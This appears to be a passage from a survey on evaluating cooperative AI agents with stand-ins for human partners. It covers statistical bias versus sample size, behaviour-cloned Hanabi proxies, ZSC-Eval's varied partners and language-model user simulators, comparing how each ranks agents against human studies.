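Suppose agent A scores 100 with people and agent B scores 90, while with the proxy they score 60 and 50. Both proxy scores are 40 points too low, but A still leads by 10 because the shared bias cancels in the comparison. If A instead scores 60 with the proxy and B scores 70, the difference is off by 20 points, and running more games with the proxy will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

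Let b be the amount by which the proxy misjudges the difference. A common way to measure an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth. For a proxy with unlimited games, this is b². For an unbiased test with n people per agent, it is 2σ²/n. The human test is therefore more accurate when

n > 2σ² / b²

If b is 0.3σ, 23 people per agent are enough for the human test to outperform the other method. If b is only 0.1σ, the human test needs more than 200 people per agent, the number at which the two methods tie.

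A human test can be more accurate than the proxy and still be unreliable. If σ is 40 points in the example above, the proxy's 20-point error is half a standard deviation, and nine people per agent are enough for a human test to be more accurate. But a test that small would still put B ahead of A about 30% of the time, while the proxy, with unlimited games, would do so every time.

Real biases may be large. In Biswas and colleagues' results for Counter Circuit, HSP was 60 points ahead of COLE with the proxy but 35 points behind with people. At face value, b is 95 points, although chance and differences in game length may explain part of it.

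The formula assumes that participants' scores are independent and have the same variance with both agents. It also assumes that the participants are typical of the people who will use the agent, which is harder to believe. The participants in Li et al. all came from one university. The Clean Up players came from a psychology department's pool and were 21.5 years old on average. Strouse et al. and McKee et al. recruited US residents who had completed at least 20 Prolific studies.

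Testing an agent only with students doesn't show how it would do with older people, however many students take part. If an unrepresentative sample shifts the measured difference by h, the human test's mean squared error becomes h² + 2σ²/n. When h is as large as b, adding participants can't make the human test more accurate than the proxy.

Researchers can't know b without testing some people. They can estimate it from a small human sample and correct the proxy's scores, but they can't assume b will be the same for the next pair of agents.

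### Small research groups

A requirement to test with people could shut out groups that lack money or experience with human studies, or lead them to run studies too small to be useful. Suppose a group tests two agents with ten people each, and the true difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. The study has about a 7% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Any significant result will exaggerate the difference at least fourfold, and about one in nine significant results will favour the worse agent. If journals mostly publish significant results, a rule that asks only for "human testing" could fill the literature with such errors.

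Large laboratories would have much less trouble paying for human testing. Koster and colleagues' final dataset has 4,952 participants, who played in live groups of four. At Prolific's recommended rate and 25 minutes per participant, a company would now pay about $35,000 for a study of that size.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share the cost through common platforms and standard interactive environments. They cite LMArena, a leaderboard based on crowdsourced judgments of AI models, and the companies that recruit patients for clinical trials.

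For two-player games, this reply is fairly convincing. Suppose an organiser tests 23 Overcooked entries together, collects scores from 167 people for each, and has every participant play with seven entries in a one-hour session. This would take about 550 people and cost a university roughly $8,800, or $380 per entry. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would cost about $2,400 per entry. The organiser would also need staff, but each group would no longer have to build an interface and run its own study. And because the organiser would test all the entries on the same pool of participants at the same time, changes in the pool between years would not affect the ranking.

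Sharing a platform works less well for large mixed-motive games, because each session still needs the same number of people online together. There may not be enough volunteers. People can get a useful answer from a chatbot while they judge it for a leaderboard, but they have less reason to spend an evening in a game where other players drive them away from resources. Someone would probably have to pay them, and a group whose agent wasn't ready in time might wait months for the next round.

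The burden also depends on the rule. A publication rule would force a small group to join such a trial, or pay for its own, before it could report any score, while a claims rule would let it report scores from tests with artificial partners straight away.

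## Models of human behaviour as stand-ins for people

A claims rule would be much easier to satisfy if a human proxy could supply the evidence. But a proxy can pick up bias from its training method as well as from the people whose games it copies.

### Copying recorded moves

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a classification problem. A neural network learns from the recordings to predict the move a person made in each situation. Its loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the person's actual move. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over all the recorded moves.

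The recordings cover only situations that people got into. A clone that makes one odd move can end up in a situation no recorded player has faced, where its next move may be little better than a guess and take it even further away. A two-player game of Hanabi lasts about 65 turns, so a clone with even a 1% chance per turn of leaving the recorded situations will do so in 48% of games. The consequences are severe in Hanabi because a third wrong play reduces the score to zero.

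In Overcooked, clones of human players are often trained on very little data. Zhang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still built theirs from the human games that Carroll and colleagues had released. They set aside some of these games to train the proxies used in testing, five for each of four kitchens and only three for Forced Coordination.

### Practice with a penalty

Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi proxies in two steps. They first cloned human play, using a network that remembers the game so far. Then they let the clone practise with copies of itself, so that it would learn to cope with situations missing from the recordings. Ordinary self-play could replace the human habits with new ones, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the clone. The full loss, which training tries to make as low as possible, is

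L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO(θ) + λ · D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP)

Here θ stands for the proxy's adjustable parameters, π_HP is the proxy's policy, and π_BC is the fixed policy of the original clone.

L_IPPO is the loss from a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, independent proximal policy optimisation. It makes moves that led to higher scores more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Each player learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. Trained with this term alone, the proxy would learn whatever conventions worked with a copy of itself.

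D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proxy's choices have moved from the clone's. In a given situation, it is the sum over all possible moves a of π_BC(a) · log(π_BC(a) / π_HP(a)). Suppose the clone plays a card 90% of the time and discards it 10% of the time. If the proxy does the same, the divergence is 0. It rises to 0.04 if the proxy shifts to 80% and 20%, and to 1.76 if the proxy swaps the two probabilities. The penalty is mild for small adjustments and heavy when the proxy rarely makes a move that the clone usually makes.

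The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. To find out how much it matters, Dizdarević and colleagues trained two-player versions that differed only in λ and ran each for 5,000 games with its own copy. These are some of the results:

| λ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
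| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone that all the agents started from predicted 67.4% of human moves. Without the penalty, practice got rid of the zero scores but halved the accuracy in predicting human moves, and the resulting agent played badly with the clone despite scoring well with itself. With a very heavy penalty, the agent stayed close to human play but kept some of the clone's tendency to collapse. The proxies in the challenge used penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.3.

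Practice helped most in three-player games. The plain clones scored zero in about 71% of these games on average, and the finished proxies in 0.27%. In two-player games, the two clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the proxies in 0.1% or less.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues presented the challenge at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its four proxies, two for each size of game, learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a Hanabi website. The organisers released only 3,079 games, partly to encourage methods that need little human data.

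The proxies are also private. Entrants register their evaluation in advance and receive a key that lets their agent play through an online interface, which shows it only what a player in its seat could see. Each entry gets one run of 1,000 games at each player count. These rules make it hard to tune an agent to the proxies or to report only the luckiest of many attempts. Entrants can also have their agents predict human moves in unreleased games.

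These are the main two-player results. A lower prediction loss means better predictions of human moves.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Agent trained to partner a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
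| Clone with penalised practice | Released games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Proxies playing together | Full dataset | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret past moves as if they came from a fixed earlier policy. At level 1 that policy is random, so a hint carries only its literal meaning. Each later level builds on the one before, and the leaderboard entry is a level-4 agent. Other-Play discourages arbitrary codes, such as giving red hints a different purpose from blue ones.

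Fictitious Co-Play's mean score is 0.1 points higher than Other-Play's, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Scores run from 0 to 25, so the standard error of a 1,000-game average could be as high as 0.4 points. Other-Play's median is 3 points higher because many of its games went well, but others went so badly that they lowered its mean. A developer choosing between the two would need to decide how much a complete failure matters.

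The small clone has the lowest prediction loss of any entry but the worst score. The agent trained to partner a clone finished second despite predicting human moves very poorly. Predicting what a person would do and being a useful partner are evidently different skills, at least when the predictor has learned only familiar situations.

The researchers also tried DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025. It averaged 5.43 in two-player games, and 9.91 when its instructions described the human conventions. In three-player games it came first with 14.62, but it played only 100 games, and off-belief learning had no three-player version. These scores are weak evidence about current language models. The challenge's blog, AH2AC2, repeats the initial leaderboard and directs readers to the official website for updates.

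One result shows why the proxies are kept secret. The researchers trained an agent to partner a clone of the entire dataset, which entrants can't do, and it averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies score together. The clone closely resembled the proxies. The agent may also be an excellent partner for people, but the score isn't evidence of that, because an agent that had only learned the proxies' peculiarities could do equally well.

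### Evidence that the proxies play like people

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the proxies on recorded games that weren't used to train the clones. In two-player games, the proxies' top-ranked move matched the person's 63% of the time, and the person's move was among their top four 95% of the time. In three-player games, the top-ranked move matched 43% or 44% of the time. Several moves are often sensible, so it isn't reasonable to expect a 100% match.

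The proxies also resemble the recorded players on two statistics. When players in the two-player dataset could give a hint, they did so 47% of the time, compared with 45% and 48% for the proxies. Players and proxies also had similar amounts of information about the cards they played. But averages are easy to match. A program could match the first statistic by giving random hints on 47% of those turns.

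The proxies worked well with the original clones too. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. This is good evidence that the proxies kept the clones' conventions, but it can't show that the clones had captured people's conventions, because both learned from the same recordings.

Finally, the researchers reviewed every move of one game and judged that the proxies had followed the human conventions on 88% of turns. Three of the errors came from one player repeatedly failing to play a blue 3 after its partner had signalled that it should. The researchers considered most of the errors human-like because the proxies had confused one convention with another. This is plausible, but the researchers were judging proxies they had built themselves, and they reviewed only one game.

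None of these checks involves a person playing with a proxy, though Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation requires it. They propose comparing people's performance and experience when they play with proxies and when they play with other people. Such a study is feasible, since participants in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* played Hanabi with both a person and artificial agents. Replacing one of those agents with a proxy would allow this comparison.

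Even then, researchers would know only that the proxy is a believable player. For a benchmark, scores with the proxy must also rank agents in the same order as scores with people would. To check this, researchers would have to test some of the agents on the leaderboard with people as well.

### Rare conventions

A proxy can predict most moves correctly and still miss habits that matter. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied this using the convention gap, which is how much less often plays fail than the literal hints predict. Their most striking case is a move that hanab.live players call a finesse, in which one player gives a hint about one card and the partner responds by playing another that no hint has touched. By a literal reading of the hints, such plays in human games should have failed 69.6% of the time, but they failed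 5.7% of the time.

Off-belief agents at every level almost never make these plays. To test whether clones do, Fukushima and Puphal trained one on 1,700 of the challenge's released games. It scored zero in every game with its own copy, so they paired it with a level-5 off-belief agent. The clone had learned the common convention that a colour hint means "play this card", with a gap for newly drawn cards of 59.9 percentage points, slightly above the off-belief agent's. But when it played a card straight after a colour hint about a different one, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people.

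The choice of partner weakens this result. A finesse only works if a partner signals it, and the off-belief agent rarely uses its hints to do so. Even a perfect copy of a human player might have mistaken an ordinary hint for a finesse and lost a life. A fairer test would pair the clone with a partner that uses the convention.

The challenge's own proxies may also do better than this clone, since they learned from far more games and were then trained further through play. When Fukushima and Puphal cloned the off-belief agent instead, the copy's pattern of conventions moved closer to the original's as the number of training games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. The challenge's organisers could find out by running the same analysis on their proxies.

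If the proxies have lost the finesse, in which a player plays a card because of a hint about another card, they are easier partners for an off-belief agent than the real players, and the top score on the leaderboard is too high. Prediction accuracy would barely reveal the problem, because these plays make up about 2% of all plays in the released games. A proxy could get every one wrong and lose at most about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

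### Novices, adaptation and conflicting interests

The recorded players all came from one community, which publishes and teaches a set of rules called the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this doesn't limit variety much, because players combine the techniques differently. But the players all started from the same guide. Fukushima and Puphal describe the games as taught play, not typical human play. They found that even pairs who appeared together only once in their data had a large convention gap, which suggests the players had learned the system before they met.

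The games also seem to be unusually well played. The lowest two-player score in the full dataset is 1, so it contains no two-player games in which the players lost all their lives. The average score was 23.09 in the challenge's data, compared with 18.52 in the separate collection from the same website that Fukushima and Puphal used, where about a fifth of the games scored below 13. A proxy that fails once in a thousand games is more reliable than many of the human players it stands in for.

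A beginner could be a very different partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simplified game between two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, in which a yellow 1 was already on the table. Gemini hinted at GPT's 1s to point out a playable red 1, but the hint also touched a useless second yellow 1. Experienced human players usually follow a convention called Good Touch, hinting only at cards that will eventually be played. GPT assumed Gemini was following it and chose the yellow card.

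Someone who had never read the guide could easily give Gemini's hint. An agent that relies on Good Touch would play well with the proxies, which are built from games that follow the same conventions, but might keep failing with that person. The leaderboard would then rank it above a more cautious agent that beginners would find easier to play with. Recordings of beginners could fix this, but the benchmark would need separate scores for beginners and for players who follow the conventions, since an average could hide a weakness with either group.

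The proxies can respond to a partner during a game, because their choices depend on everything that has happened in it so far. Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to take account of a partner who uses different conventions. However, the proxies learned mostly from games between players who shared conventions, so they have had little training with unfamiliar partners. They also start every game afresh, so the challenge measures something closer to a series of first meetings. A person, by contrast, might need five games to learn what an agent means by its colour hints and then play well with it for years.

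It is harder to judge whether this method of building proxies would work for mixed-motive games. Dizdarević and colleagues borrowed the penalty from earlier work that included Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, so it isn't limited to games with a shared score. But in Hanabi, they could safely assume that people want the team to score more. A person who has been driven out of an orchard may give up fruit of their own to punish the culprits. If the proxy's reward counts only its own fruit, practice will tend to remove this behaviour, and only the penalty will help preserve it. The proxy would then be easier to exploit than the people it represents.

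The builders of a human model could choose a reward that includes fairness or revenge, but they would need to know how much people care about each. They would also need recordings of people facing agents that exclude them. Games between people might not include such exclusion, and a model trained to imitate those games could then only guess how people would respond to it.

### Partners designed to be varied

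ZSC-Eval, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, avoids human data altogether. Its designers assume that they can describe what future partners will be like through rewards for particular events. A test partner's reward at each step is

r_w = r + φ · w

where r is the ordinary game reward, φ records which events have just happened, and w gives each event a bonus or penalty. In Overcooked, for example, a weight of −20 on delivering soup cancels the 20 points a delivery earns, so the partner does better by leaving deliveries to the other cook. Other weights make partners like or dislike fetching onions, collecting dishes or standing still. The researchers allow at most three such preferences at once and keep the game reward in the formula, which discourages sabotage.

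The researchers train each candidate partner together with a second agent that receives only the game reward. This second agent approximates the partner's *best response*, the policy that scores highest with it. The researchers generate up to 194 candidates, drop any that can't deliver a single soup with their best response, and choose up to 30 for the test.

Many of these candidates require the same response from a teammate. For example, whether a partner idles in the left corner or the right, the other cook has to do everything. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners so that the best responses to them differ, a criterion they call best-response diversity. They represent each best response as a vector θ of event counts, build a matrix K with entries θᵢ · θⱼ, and look for a set of partners for which K has a large determinant.

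If two partners' best responses have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is 1. It falls to 0.36 if the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and to 0 if they are identical. The researchers also add half-trained versions of the chosen partners to vary their skill.

The score, best-response proximity, is what an agent earns with a partner divided by what the best response to that partner earns. Suppose an agent earns 40 points with a weak partner, where the best response earns 50, and 100 points with a strong partner, where the best response earns 200. Its ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, so it came much closer to the best response with the weak partner, even though it earned fewer points. The final figure is the average of the middle half of the ratios. Wang and colleagues found that current methods came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts.

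The choice of events limits this approach, as its authors acknowledge, because nobody can list everything partners might do in a complicated task. In Overcooked, the researchers gave no bonus for putting onions on the counter, although people in the study by Biswas and colleagues often tried to start cooperating that way. Selecting partners for best-response diversity partly made up for this, because the chosen partners used the counter more often in Coordination Ring.

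### ZSC-Eval's human experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people at their university and kept valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35. Each person played 14 one-minute rounds with seven agents in two kitchens, with the agents and kitchens in random order. They compare rankings for five of the seven agents. The last column gives the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relationship.

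| Kitchen | Partners | Order, best to worst | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | – |
| | ZSC-Eval | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | 0.90 |
| | Human proxy | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | MEP, COLE, FCP, HSP, self-play | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play | – |
| | ZSC-Eval | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play | 1.00 |
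| | Human proxy | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | 0.60 |
| | Self-play agents | COLE, FCP, MEP, HSP, self-play | 0.10 |

In the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit, evaluation with ZSC-Eval's partners, which never learned from human data, ranked the agents in exactly the same order as evaluation with people, while the behaviour-cloned proxy put the best agent third. This is encouraging, but the proxy did just as well in Coordination Ring, so the case for using ZSC-Eval instead of a cloned proxy depends on one layout.

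The comparison also covers very few agents, only five. Self-play predictably came last in every ranking, so only the order of the other four was in doubt. A random ordering of those four would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking exactly, and a 1 in 6 chance of doing at least as well as ZSC-Eval did in Coordination Ring. Two other tested agents were left out of the comparison, and including them might have raised or lowered the agreement.

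ZSC-Eval may favour HSP, one of the methods it tests. HSP trains its agents with partners built from event rewards, and ZSC-Eval builds its test partners in much the same way, so the training and test partners may be similar. HSP came first in 48% of the comparisons in the wider benchmark, which covered nine kitchens and three population sizes. People also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, so the advantage may be deserved. But in Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked it one place higher than people did.

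A bigger problem is that no proxy could have agreed with both these results and those of Biswas and colleagues, who tested agents from the same four methods with people in the same kitchen, Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues' ranking was COLE, MEP, HSP, FCP, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite order for five of the six pairs of methods. Chance may be partly responsible, because Biswas and colleagues' sample was small. The agents probably differed too, since Wang and colleagues trained their own and simplified COLE to save time.

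### When a proxy's ranking counts as evidence about people

The human ranking has to be repeatable before anyone can judge a proxy against it. Researchers can check this by having two separate groups of people play with the same trained agents. If the agents' average scores in the two groups correlate at 0.64, even a perfect proxy would be expected to correlate at only about 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with either group's scores. A proxy that reached 0.75 would then be close to that limit, but without the second group, researchers might mistake the same result for a serious flaw in the proxy.

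The proxy should then predict that ranking for agents its builders did not use to design or adjust it. A dozen agents from different methods would be a reasonable minimum, and enough of them should perform similarly that a proxy can't do well just by ranking self-play last. If users will choose among the top few agents, the rankings need to agree on those agents as well as across the whole list. If the claim is about an expected score rather than a ranking, the proxy's scores also need to match those obtained with people.

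Some of the necessary data may already exist. Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PECAN*, tested their Overcooked agents with both clones and people. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) does the same and reports that its agent scored 22% to 47% higher with people than a rival method's agent. If researchers published every agent's score with both kinds of partner, along with the trained agents, others could pool the results and measure how well agents' rankings with clones predict their rankings with people.

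A proxy's builders should also state which population it represents and test it with people from that population. The Hanabi proxies might pass such a test with experienced hanab.live players but fail it with beginners. If people will use an agent repeatedly, the proxy's play should change over successive games about as much as people's does. In a mixed-motive game, a proxy that an agent treats badly should retaliate, forgive and walk away about as often as people do.

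Average agreement between a proxy and people isn't enough when a rare event can cause most of the damage. Builders should list the situations in which a mistake would be serious, such as a finesse in Hanabi or a blocked corridor in Overcooked, and compare the proxy with people in each. If the recordings contain too few examples of a situation, builders can set it up and ask people to play from there.

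The Hanabi proxies and ZSC-Eval's partners have not yet met all these conditions. For now, a score of 21.04 in the Hanabi challenge supports the claim that an agent plays well with programs trained on one community's games. Under a claims rule, its developers would still need to test it in games with people from that community before saying that it plays well with them.

A proxy that passes these tests once could still produce misleading rankings later. Suppose it has a quirk that gives 5 extra points to any agent that exploits it. If no agent in the validation study found the quirk, the ranking of those agents could be accurate. A later agent, trained to score well with similar proxies, might find it and move to the top of the leaderboard without being any better with people. Keeping the proxy private makes this less likely, but entrants can still build their own versions from the released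 games. The organisers should therefore retest the leading agents with people whenever a new kind of agent takes first place.

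## Language models playing the human

The Hanabi proxies learned from almost 150,000 recorded games. A language model can simulate a user from just a written description of the person and what they want, so researchers can use one for tasks they have never recorded people doing.

### How a simulated customer works

*τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, tests an agent acting as a customer-service assistant for a shop or an airline.

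1. The simulator receives a description of a customer and a goal, such as exchanging one item in an order and returning another.
2. The simulator and the agent exchange messages. The agent can look up and change records in a database, but it must follow the company's policy.
3. A program checks whether the database has ended up in the one correct state and whether the agent's messages contained the required information. The agent either passes or fails.

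*J-tau* (2026) describes a newer part of the benchmark, in which the agent helps customers fix their mobile phones. The simulated customer has its own tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through using them. As in the Overcooked kitchen divided by a counter, neither side can do the whole job alone.

To add a new kind of business, researchers write new descriptions, a policy and a database instead of recording thousands of conversations or training a proxy. But simulators that run on a company's servers can become unavailable. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using a model from the original τ-bench experiments, but its developer had retired it in October 2025.

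### Same agent, different customer

Seshadri and colleagues tested one agent, GPT-4o, and changed only the model that played the customer. Over three runs of the 115 shop tasks, the agent's average success rate was 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two developers who chose different customer models could therefore report scores about 9 points apart for the same agent. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in training.

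Other benchmarks may be less sensitive to the choice of simulator. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which also tests tool-using agents with a simulated user, reports standard deviations across simulators of only 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two scores, compared with about 4 points for the four averages above. Designers can easily check how much scores on their own benchmark vary between simulators. Stable scores don't show that the simulators resemble people, though, because the simulators could all differ from people in the same way.

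### People on the same tasks

Seshadri and colleagues also had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. They used 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They had set the levels by running every task five times with a simulated customer.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, close to the simulated average of 50%. But the average hid errors in both directions. On tasks that had failed in every simulated run, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with 60% simulated success, it managed only 39.0%. To stop such errors from cancelling out, the researchers calculated

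calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulators at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result for US participants was 15.1 points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a 20% success rate has a 33% chance of failing five runs in a row, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than their scores suggest. This doesn't easily explain the 21-point drop on the moderate tasks, although that group contains only three tasks.

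The simulator also fitted some groups better than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, starting with the group it fitted best:

| Participants | Calibration error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Within the United States, the gap between the two dialects was significant across all ages, even after the researchers accounted for education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American English in that age group took part. A benchmark with one simulated customer gives a single score, which doesn't show how results differ between groups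 of users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 shop and airline tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

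The conversations suggest why. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, including the order number and date, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain and simulators to politely try another approach. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages.

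Zhou and colleagues score each such habit from 0 to 100 with the formula 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's rate and H is people's. GPT-4o would get about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. They combine these scores with measures of calibration and agreement on ratings into one index. On that index, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models have closed the gap.

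Simulators can also rate the agent after a conversation. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and whether it would use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the task had succeeded. Of the conversations that the automatic score marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. The score may still be right, because a customer may be satisfied with a refund that company policy forbids.

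The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might therefore spend too little time improving how the agent recovers from misunderstandings.

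However, the people in both studies were acting out a script. Real customers know which shoes they want to return, so they may make fewer mistakes than someone working from instructions. They also have their own money at stake, so they may be less patient.

### Trusting an answer and choosing a product

Simulators are not always too agreeable. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce Rel-A.I., a study in which 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", then chose whether to use the hidden answer or look it up themselves. Rel-A.I. reported how often people relied on the AI for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty.

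Wang and Hu gave the 90 questions to open-weight models. In their main test, the models chose between options A and B, with the options in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability of relying on the AI. These are the rates for two subjects:

| Subject and wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, strong certainty | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics, moderate | 58.5% | 35.0% | 48.8% |
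| Mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, strong certainty | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Law, moderate | 49.6% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

The models partly reproduced the order of the conditions. For three of the four models in this test, the rank correlation with people across all 15 combinations was between 0.84 and 0.88, mainly because people and models both relied on the AI less when it sounded less certain. But even the closest model, Mistral Small, had rates that differed from people's by an average of 22.5 points.

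The models were also poor at estimating how much the subject mattered. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with 50 new people would be off by about 3.5. Wang and Hu had to guess which wording had accompanied which question. They also tested no frontier model, so newer simulators may do better.

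Changing the prompt can fix one problem and worsen another. In a separate test, Wang and Hu gave Phi-3.5-mini a variety of personas, which cut its average error in the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error in the subject differences from 10.3 to 17.2. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

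A simulator can also match people's overall behaviour without matching their choices. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, and then had a language model repeat the tasks as each person's "digital twin". The twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but person and twin chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs. Even the 0.9 may be less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always bought would get the same score if 82% of people bought something.

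### Simulated personalities in cooperative games

*CollabBench* (2026) tries to make simulated partners more varied. It uses a version of Overcooked with messages and a game in which two players collect objects around a house. The researchers created the simulated partners in four steps.

1. They wrote prompts with low, medium or high levels of the Big Five personality traits, a standard set in psychology, and had several language models play the games in character.
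2. They grouped similar stretches of play and had a model summarise each group as a profile. One profile describes an anxious player who keeps asking for confirmation and often drops items and picks them up again.
3. They had a model play each profile while another judged whether its reasoning fitted the personality and its actions fitted the reasoning.
4. Experts checked the profiles with the highest scores.

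These players were harder to work with than the standard partners. When DeepSeek-V3.1 played both parts, the household tasks took 9.3% more steps and Overcooked scores fell by 23.1%.

Besides the expert check, the researchers compared the judge's scores with human ratings. When DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge they used, rated how consistent the players were, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings. This is good evidence that the anxious profile produces recognisably anxious play. But the researchers didn't compare the simulated players with real people playing the same games. The profiles all came from how language models behave when told to have a certain personality, so they would lack any human habit that the models don't imitate.

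Fifteen people played the household game to test the agents the researchers had trained. They played with an untrained model, one trained only for efficiency, and one also trained to be considerate. Both trained agents finished faster than the untrained one, and people rated the considerate one more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic. The researchers had also trained an agent without the varied personalities, but the participants didn't play with it, so the study can't show whether practising with varied simulated players makes an agent better with people.

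### Partners who resist, retaliate or leave

An overly agreeable simulator could hide failures that appear only when a partner resists, makes a mistake or retaliates. This is an inference, because most comparisons between simulators and people come from customer service and shopping. The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier shows how much these hidden failures could matter.

Suppose a share q of partners cooperate whatever happens, and the rest start by cooperating and then copy the agent's last move. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 points with either kind of partner. One that always defects earns an average of

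50q + 14(1 − q)

The defector outscores the cooperator when q is above about 44%. If 20% of people are that forgiving, the defector averages 21.2 points with them, which is less than the cooperator. But if 80% of the simulated partners are that forgiving, its average rises to 42.8 and it outscores the cooperator. An evaluation using the simulator would then rank the selfish agent first, even though the cooperator does better with people.

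A few studies have compared language models with people in such games. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told five small open models to act as human players for 100 rounds and compared them with published human results. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions, and two other models stayed above 87%. Phi Mini cooperated less than people with a fixed partner (28.0%) but more when partners changed (50.0%).

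This was a small student project, and the models are old. It also provides little evidence about whether Qwen, the most cooperative model, would retaliate. Qwen earned 300 points, the score for mutual cooperation in every round, so its partner never defected.

Simulators may also be too selfish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a game in which players contribute to a group and share the benefits equally, however much each has put in. Models trained to reason before answering were less cooperative and tended to free-ride on others' contributions. A benchmark that used such a model in place of a human could make a generous agent look naive. Researchers therefore need to check the particular simulator they use rather than apply a standard correction for excessive cooperation.

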